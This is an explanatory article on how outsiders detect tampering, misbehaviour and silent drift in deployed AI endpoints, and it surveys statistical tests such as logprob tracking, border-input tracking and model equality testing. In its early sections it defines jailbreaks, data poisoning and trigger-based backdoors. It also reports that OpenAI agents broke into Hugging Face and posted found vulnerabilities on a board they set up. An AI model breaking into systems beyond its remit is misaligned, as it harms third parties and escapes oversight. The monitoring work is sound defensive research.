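# Detecting manipulation, misbehaviour and drift in deployed AI systems from outside

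## What an outsider can see of a deployed AI system

Outside monitoring means checking how an AI system behaves once people are using it, without help from the provider. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and serves it to users, whether or not it built the model. The system may be a chatbot, a search engine that writes its own answers, or an agent, which is a program that lets a language model search the web, run code and act on other sites. The provider can inspect the model and read its logs. Outsiders have only the system's answers and refusals, public posts, and the traces the system leaves on other people's servers. University groups, newsrooms and individual developers use this material to find out whether someone has tampered with a system, whether it is doing damage that nobody asked for, and whether its behaviour has changed.

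### The layers between a model and its user

Several layers of software and hardware shape a chatbot's answer, and a change in any of them can alter it.

The innermost layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and that the model uses to predict text. Providers change them through further training, or fine-tuning. The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user writes. The operator can edit it in minutes. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), changes to claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with the problem while the company worked on a training fix for later models. Developers who call the model from their own programs write their own system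 prompts, so a fix like this does not reach them.

Safety filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but the two have different filters. Fable 5's filters send cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus on those tasks. Filters also distort outside measurement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, or 55.56% if refusals count as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An outsider also can't tell from a refusal alone whether it came from the model or a filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes both refusals trained into the model and separate classifiers around it.

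The model that answers a request may not be the one the user chose. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable request goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. A developer's program gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check search results, files and stored memory as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models between messages when a conversation became emotional. OpenAI also describes extra safety checks for GPT-5.6 that depend on an account's recent activity. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may therefore get different treatment.

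The harness surrounds all this. It is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and context. It assembles the text the model reads, turns the output into actions and feeds back the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent in this loop that, given the same message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation to a human in a third. The last layer is the serving hardware and the software that runs the model on it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

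The case of Fable 5 shows how poorly outsiders can tell these layers apart. At launch, the model had a hidden limit on help with building frontier language models. The original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. With any of these, a user would have received a somewhat weaker answer. Anthropic estimated that the limit affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics learned of it from a paragraph in a 319-page document, and a day after release the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

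### Manipulation, misbehaviour and drift

Manipulation means that a person interferes with the system. Attackers may run a campaign of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They may also use data poisoning, planting material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. Someone with inside access may rewrite the system prompt or install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger.

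Misbehaviour comes from the system itself, without an attacker. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees later told a security conference that the agents had set up a message board and posted information about vulnerabilities they had found, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves while its name stays the same, whatever the cause. Much of it comes from ordinary maintenance. Early in 2026, Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and developers complained that it had become worse, as Goldman also reported.

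These categories describe causes, but an outsider sees effects. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, served users with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. All three were the same kind of change in the same layer, so the public has to rely on xAI's word for which were sabotage and which was an accident.

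Detecting a change and explaining it are separate tasks. Chauvin and colleagues built a statistical test for silent changes but did not try to distinguish a new model from new hardware, because either can break a user's application. Finding the cause takes further evidence. If the change appears in the provider's app but not when programs call the model directly, the weights are probably not the cause. Sometimes the provider announces the cause. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a retrained filter cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anyone tracking refusals on biology questions could have seen the drop, but would have needed the announcement to know that Anthropic had retrained a filter and not the model.

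### Four vantage points

The most controlled way to watch a system is to send it probes, which are fixed questions that the observer repeats. The observer compares the new answers with a record of earlier ones, called the baseline. Probes usually go to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves one named model to programs. Probes cost money and reveal changes only in the behaviour they test.

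An outsider can read what a system publishes with almost no effort. Some chatbots post on social networks, and coding agents submit changes to public software projects. These posts and changes show how the system behaves under real conditions, though the observer usually sees only part of what prompted them.

Website owners can also record the system's visits in a server log, which shows which pages a visitor fetched and when. Companies' crawlers are usually identified by name in these logs. Anthropic states that site owners can easily identify ClaudeBot, the crawler that gathers its training data. Operators who want to hide their system's visits will not include its name, so some researchers run a honeypot, a decoy system that records whoever attacks or uses it.

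Users' reports and logs cover far more situations than any test set, but they are the hardest evidence to check. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a user reported asking for one model and getting a smaller one. The user cited the name the chatbot gave for itself and a debug panel that listed both models. The panel is better evidence, since models are often wrong about their own names, but it cannot show how many other users had the same experience.

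### Tokens, temperature and log probabilities

Most outsiders have black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some extra numbers, usually log probabilities.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each step it gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$ and $T$ as the temperature, the probability is

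$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and near zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2, and over 99.99% at temperature 0.1.

A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1. For the 73% token, it is about −0.31. If fine-tuning lowered that probability to 71%, someone reading only the text would need thousands of answers to notice, but the logprob would change immediately. Not every provider returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

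Identical requests can still produce different answers at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that an answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can flip the choice when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and one different token early in an answer can change the rest. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still lists this variation as a problem for benchmarks and regression tests. Agents also vary because the web pages and databases they consult change.

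### False alarms and missed changes

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, an observer has to check whether today's difference is larger than the usual variation. The standard measure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. Suppose a model has for months answered "yes" to a certain probe half the time, and today it answers "yes" in nine of ten runs. If the model hasn't changed, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur in about 2% of ten-run batches, so the p-value is 0.02. The probability that the model is unchanged is a different number, because it also depends on how often models change.

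An observer who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that when nothing has changed, one test in twenty will still report a change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly. Testing each endpoint every hour at the 5% level would produce about 227 false alarms a day. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce that to four or five but would miss more of the small changes. Taking more samples per test reduces the misses but costs more. Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using a score called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

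### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought drift to public attention. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by giving them the same questions at temperature 0.1. OpenAI openly offered both dated versions, so the question was how much had changed.

GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal between March and June. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers", another arithmetic puzzle, fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

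The researchers also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version, a check that many later complaints about decline have lacked. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper had measured behaviour, but readers were taking it for ability. The June model wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the file from running. The later version of the paper supports their objection. With the extra text removed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. Formatting could also make a model seem to improve more than it had. GPT-4's score on questions that required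 several lookups rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the surrounding software had been unable to parse the March model's answers.

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested the models' ability to identify primes using only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", so neither was testing for divisors. The later version of the paper includes composites and still shows a large fall in accuracy. The choice of composites probably explains much of this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that answers "prime" unless it finds an easy divisor would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and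 Kapoor's. Both sides agree that the June model had stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and whether it still could made little difference to a developer whose product relied on that reasoning.

### Why one-off audits fail

An audit of the 2023 kind compares a system on two dates. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler of the University of Pennsylvania argue for repeating the same questions daily or weekly over long periods. They give four reasons, abbreviated as DEEP: the systems are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

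A deployed AI system's answers vary at random and change with the live web content fed into them, and providers do not always disclose changes to models or system prompts. One preliminary estimate is that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 repeats of each prompt, which makes monitoring many topics in many languages expensive. AI systems are also embedded in filters, apps and devices, so a result from one product may not hold for another that advertises the same model.

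Personalisation is the harder obstacle for probes. Chatbots now store users' names, jobs, preferences and past conversations and use them in later answers. A tester with a fresh account sees what a new user would see, which may differ from what someone who has used the chatbot for two years sees.

Outputs are also short-lived. An AI-written search answer disappears when the user closes the page, and nobody can find out later how a system would have answered a question it wasn't asked last month, unless the provider still offers the old version. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison in 2023 because OpenAI still served the March version. Otherwise, the only baseline is one that somebody recorded before the problem began.

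## Statistical tests that detect a silent change in a model

Monitoring only works if someone can afford to keep it going. DailyBench ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, but it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Researchers have since developed tests that can monitor an endpoint for as little as 14 cents a year. These tests use far fewer tokens than benchmarks because they check only whether a model's output has changed, not how good its answers are. An observer can then run the expensive benchmarks only after a test detects a change.

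### Logprob tracking

In logprob tracking, the observer sends an endpoint the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The observer uses only the logprobs returned with that token, which cover the most likely candidates for its position. Fireworks and Azure return five logprobs, xAI returns eight, and the other providers that Chauvin and colleagues used return 20. The observer repeats the request $N$ times and compares the $N$ lists with $N$ lists from an earlier period.

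Logprobs fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, because of the rounding effects that come with batching. GPT-4.1's logprobs for "x" wandered around stable averages for two weeks in August 2025. The test therefore compares averages. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the observer fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that list, since the missing value can't be higher. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ as token $i$'s average logprob in the earlier period, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as its average in the later one, and $n$ as the number of different tokens in all the lists, the test statistic is

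$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

$S$ is the average absolute change in the tokens' logprobs. Suppose only two tokens appear, and their probabilities go from 73% and 27% to 71% and 29%. Their logprobs go from −0.31 and −1.31 to −0.34 and −1.24, so $S$ is about 0.05.

Whether 0.05 is a lot depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates. A permutation test takes this into account without assuming anything about the shape of the fluctuations. The observer pools all $2N$ lists, splits them at random into two groups of $N$, calculates $S$ for the two groups, and repeats this $B$ times. If nothing has changed, the real division into earlier and later lists is no different from a random one, and its $S$ should be unremarkable. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one:

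$$p=\frac{\text{number of random splits with }S_{\text{random}}\ge S_{\text{real}}}{B}$$

Ten lists on each side allow 184,756 different splits, so even a sample this small can produce a very low p-value.

The reply to "x" can reveal an update meant for, say, medical questions, because a model calculates every token's score by passing the input through all its layers. Fine-tuning typically changes all the weights in those layers, and so does quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Earlier research also found that fine-tuning a model on one subject alters its answers on others. The effect on the reply to "x" is tiny, but logprobs are precise enough to show it. Longer prompts hardly help. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 1% over the shortest.

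Some changes do not affect the first token. A provider can shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop, which does not change how an answer begins. Safeguards that act only on certain requests are even harder to detect. The letter "x" would presumably not have triggered the hidden limit on Fable 5.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The original models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned some variants for between 1 and 512 steps, with one training example per step. The examples were ordinary conversations between users and GPT-4, which made the fine-tuning hard to detect because the models already wrote in much the same way. For other variants,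 the researchers deleted a share of the weights, from about 0.1% up to all of them, or added random noise.

The researchers mixed their probes with other people's real prompts to imitate a busy server. For each variant they ran 1,000 tests, each comparing ten samples per prompt from the original with ten from the variant. Another 1,000 tests compared each original with itself, to measure $S$ when nothing has changed. They used the same procedure to test two existing methods. One was a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other was Model Equality Testing, which compares longer completions and which researchers mostly use to check a model's identity.

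| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking and the algebra questions scored highest, but their confidence intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall. It is clearly cheaper, though, and much better at detecting small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about a thousandth of a model's weights had been deleted, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

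The costs in the table assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt per hour. At that rate, an observer spends 14 cents a year, but a test needs ten new samples, so the observer has to wait ten hours after a change to collect them. Taking all ten samples every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the combined weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as a single full step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of components in a LoRA update. Any update to a layer is a sum of independent components with sizes $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and its total size is the square root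 of $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots$. The LoRA updates in the benchmark could contain at most eight components per layer, so at best they reproduced the eight largest components of a full update and lost the rest. Both kinds of training also used the same very low learning rate. Developers usually train LoRA at a much higher rate, so real LoRA updates are probably easier to detect than these.

### Border inputs

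Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only the text of the reply. A border input is a prompt for which the model's top two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely.

When two tokens are tied, sampling at low temperature makes a small change in either score easy to detect. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an observer would need roughly ten thousand samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%, which an observer would notice in a handful of samples. Without a tie, a low temperature hides the change. If one token leads by a full point, the model practically always picks it at temperature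 0.01, both before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$, and let $v_i$ be the rate at which its score moves as the weights change in some direction. How easily even the best possible test can detect a small change in that direction depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\left[\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\right]$$

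The expression in brackets is the variance of $v$ across the tokens that the model might pick. When one token leads, lowering the temperature piles all the probability onto it. The variance then shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2\to 0\quad\text{as }T\to 0.$$

When $k\ge 2$ tokens tie for the lead, each keeps a probability of $1/k$ however low the temperature goes. The variance stays above zero while $1/T^2$ grows without limit, so

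$$\mathrm{SNR}^2\to\infty\quad\text{as }T\to 0.$$

With two tied tokens, the ratio approaches $(v_1-v_2)^2/4T^2$. The theorem's one exception is an update that moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost no update does.

Exact ties between token scores would almost never occur if computers calculated with perfect precision, but rounding and the usual fluctuations between requests make them fairly common. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the observer sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. Three samples reveal an even tie 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two. The number of samples per prompt makes little difference to the total number of requests. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two samples per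 prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four.

The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after trying 2,000. They could not search two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the model produced was not visible. Results also varied between hosts of the same model. An earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint and none on Amazon's.

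A border input for one model is seldom a border input for another. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model are 2.4 times higher than for other prompts. For a different model, they are only 1.07 times higher. This is why border inputs detect changes so well, but the observer may need to find new ones after each change. A search costs about half a cent per endpoint.

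### Error rates with three new samples

The simplest way to use a border input is to compare which tokens appear. The observer takes $n_1$ reference samples at the start and $n_2$ new samples at each check, and raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets. Chauvin and colleagues call this a support mismatch, where the support is the set of tokens the model can produce.

If $k$ tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed, a false alarm requires at least one token to be absent from one of the two sets by chance. The probability of this is limited by

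$$P(\text{false alarm})\le k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

The test used 50 reference samples and three new ones. With two tied tokens, the bound on the false-alarm probability is $2\times2^{-50}+2\times2^{-3}$, or about 25%. Nearly all of this comes from the three new samples, which all match as often as three coin tosses do. An observer who checked one prompt every hour would get about six false alarms a day.

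For missed changes, let $q_1$ be the share of the old tied tokens that are still possible after the change, and $q_2$ the share of the new ones that were possible before it. A change goes unnoticed only if every sample happens to be a token that both versions can produce, so

$$P(\text{miss})\le q_1^{\,n_1}\,q_2^{\,n_2}$$

An update usually breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same one of the two tokens every time. Then $q_1$ is ½ and $q_2$ is 1, so the bound is $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. The observer would miss the change only if all 50 reference samples had happened to be that token.

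With these sample sizes, the test almost never misses a collapsed tie but raises far too many false alarms. The false-alarm rate can exceed 25%, because that bound assumes an even tie. If the model picks one token 80% of the time and the other 20%, three samples will agree 52% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. Taking ten new samples would lower the false-alarm bound for an even tie to 0.2%, but that is more than three times as many. Chauvin and colleagues prove that no decision rule can remove the trade-off, because for any test with $n$ samples on each side, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed collapse add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$.

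Spreading the samples over several prompts is cheaper. The experiments used three samples from each of five border inputs and replaced the yes-or-no rule with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no token in common. If two tokens each have a half share in one set, three identical samples of either token in the other set give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17.

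The observer averages this distance over the five prompts. If nothing has changed, the average is usually around 0.25 and reaches 0.5 only when each of the five prompts gives three matching answers, which has a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand. If an update collapses all five ties, the average is 0.5 at every check. A lower threshold can catch updates that collapse only some of the ties, but it produces more false alarms. In the experiments, ten samples from each of five prompts gave a better AUC than 50 samples from a single prompt.

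On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 on models after a single step of fine-tuning. The next-best method that works without logprobs, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for a similar cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. The $2.20 covers a complete test every hour, so it should be compared with the $1.40 figure for logprob tracking, not the 14 cents.

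### What the field studies found

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent the prompt "x" every hour and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

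These thresholds are much stricter than anything in the TinyChange experiments. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The researchers chose them to avoid false alarms on unstable endpoints, but an alarm would probably not have gone off after a single step of fine-tuning, which the same method detects in the laboratory.

The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint, so there may have been fewer separate events. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are published. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI, which mainly sell closed models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years,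 while those run by the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1, about ten times the rate.

One alarm came after a change to DeepSeek-R1 at the provider Crusoe, when a different token became the most likely reply to "x". A change like that could matter to users. Another came from a model at Chutes, where the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. This probably means that someone made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back, which may have made no practical difference.

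For the B3IT field study, Chauvin and colleagues started from an earlier list of 93 endpoints, separate from the 131 in the later search. They found border inputs on 53 of them and took three samples per prompt every day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for equally long, so a few misleading samples on one day could not count as a change. Eight endpoints met this rule, a rate of roughly 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers made more changes. At these endpoints' prices, hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

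Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have done the same.

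The logprob study got even less confirmation. The researchers wrote to several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate without knowing when nothing had changed, or a miss rate without a list of every change, and no provider supplied either. The laboratory results can't supply these rates because they come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, tested with different alarm rules. The confirmed change was also easy to detect because the provider had replaced the whole model. The field studies are good evidence that commercial endpoints change without notice, but they don't establish how often this happens or how many smaller changes the tests missed.

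### Longer texts and larger samples

TinyChange contains no altered system prompts, the kind of change behind Grok's three incidents in 2025. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested altered prompts, using longer texts. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews. They then added a line to its system prompt that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but told it to ignore this description, and collected another 3,000 reviews.

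Individual reviews looked normal. The researchers scored the wording of each one from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the scores from before and after the prompt changed. At each possible score, the test compares the share of texts in each set at or below that score, and its statistic is the largest difference. The average score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test gave a p-value of about $5\times10^{-26}$. A third set, from a prompt that called the model the brightest and happiest, also scored lower than the original, at 0.48. The test reliably detected that the prompt had changed, but the scores would have misled anyone trying to guess what the new line said.

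Large samples of text can also expose a change that affects only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A B3IT check uses 15 samples, so only two or three would have come from the faulty servers. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two OpenAI models in varying proportions and compared the word counts of the mixtures. With 11,000 texts in each set, they detected a shift of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time, but never detected a two-point shift. With 22,000 texts, they detected a two-point shift 84% of the time.

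These sample sizes are expensive. At the GPT-4.1 prices used for the other methods, 11,000 texts as long as the newer OpenAI model's would cost about $37 per check. The results also come from five old models, four of which OpenAI had retired by January 2024.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system between these extremes, called Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests per check, always from the same set of prompts, and converts the first token of each reply into a vector $X$ or $Y$, depending on whether it comes from the old or the new sample. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance,

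$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further draws from the same samples. This is the typical distance between the two samples, counted twice, minus the typical distance within each. It is zero if the endpoint's behaviour hasn't changed. The system adds up the distances over all prompts and runs a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence from one check to the next, so that a small but lasting difference eventually sets off an alarm.

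Leshin and colleagues tried five kinds of change on models that they hosted themselves, including a new model family, new serving software and quantization. The next hourly check detected each of them except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks. The trial produced no false alarms, but it was too small to establish that the rate is low. Unlike B3IT, the method uses the same prompts for every endpoint and keeps them after a change, so the observer never has to search for new ones.

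In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The logprob study had no such confirmation. The case also shows that a genuine alarm can have nothing to do with the model's weights. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the company that built the model, had triggered none. DeepInfra may have been changing its service constantly or spreading requests over servers that behaved differently, and the alarms alone don't distinguish the two.

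Several newer tests use the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. A model asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100 will favour certain numbers, which differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, recorded such preferences for 165 models at about 21 cents each. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use 250 requests per check, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the models they priced. Both tests mainly identify which model an endpoint is serving, but an observer can also compare an endpoint's results with its earlier ones to detect a change. Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings can set off their test even when the model is the same.

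Ordinary drift is a problem for any test that relies on an old baseline. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, with identical questions and settings. At low effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it answers, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. At high effort, it stayed between 0.89 and 0.97. The swings at low effort are useful to know about when tracking the model over time, but someone using last month's results to check whether a reseller is honest could mistake them for fraud.

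## Checking whether a provider serves the model it names

Tests for silent changes compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. Providers have a financial incentive to substitute smaller or quantized models, which cost less to run. Relays, which resell access to other companies' models, can do this easily because their customers never see where a request goes. An outsider can check a model's identity by comparing the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the named model, known as the reference.

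Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model a provider is serving. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The models often gave their family name and developer, but direct questions about their size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also fake the family name through the system prompt. When the researchers used it to tell other companies' models that they were Llama, their answers usually agreed.

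### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of text from the endpoint and the reference. In their main experiments, they took 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected an average of ten continuations of each from both sources, up to 50 tokens long. They measured the similarity of two continuations with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both have the same token:

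$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $y$ and $y'$ as two reference continuations of a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ as two from the endpoint, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose two reference continuations typically match in 20 of 50 positions, and so do two endpoint continuations, but a reference continuation and an endpoint continuation match in only 14. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the endpoint serves the same model, the mixed pairs should match as often as the others, and the MMD should be about zero. A permutation test gives the p-value.

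The test's median power (its probability of raising an alarm when there is a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. However, commercial endpoints often return text rather than separate tokens, so an outsider has to compare characters, which is harder. In that setting, the test still caught every swap between model families and 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Its power against 8-bit quantization of the 8-billion version was only 7%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

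In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models at nine providers. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost at most 93 cents. All four endpoints at Together AI passed. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, a connection disclosed in the paper.

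A failure doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but its continuations were sensible and unusually similar to one another. A lower temperature than the researchers requested could produce the same result. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed could be using 8-bit quantization, which the test has low power to detect.

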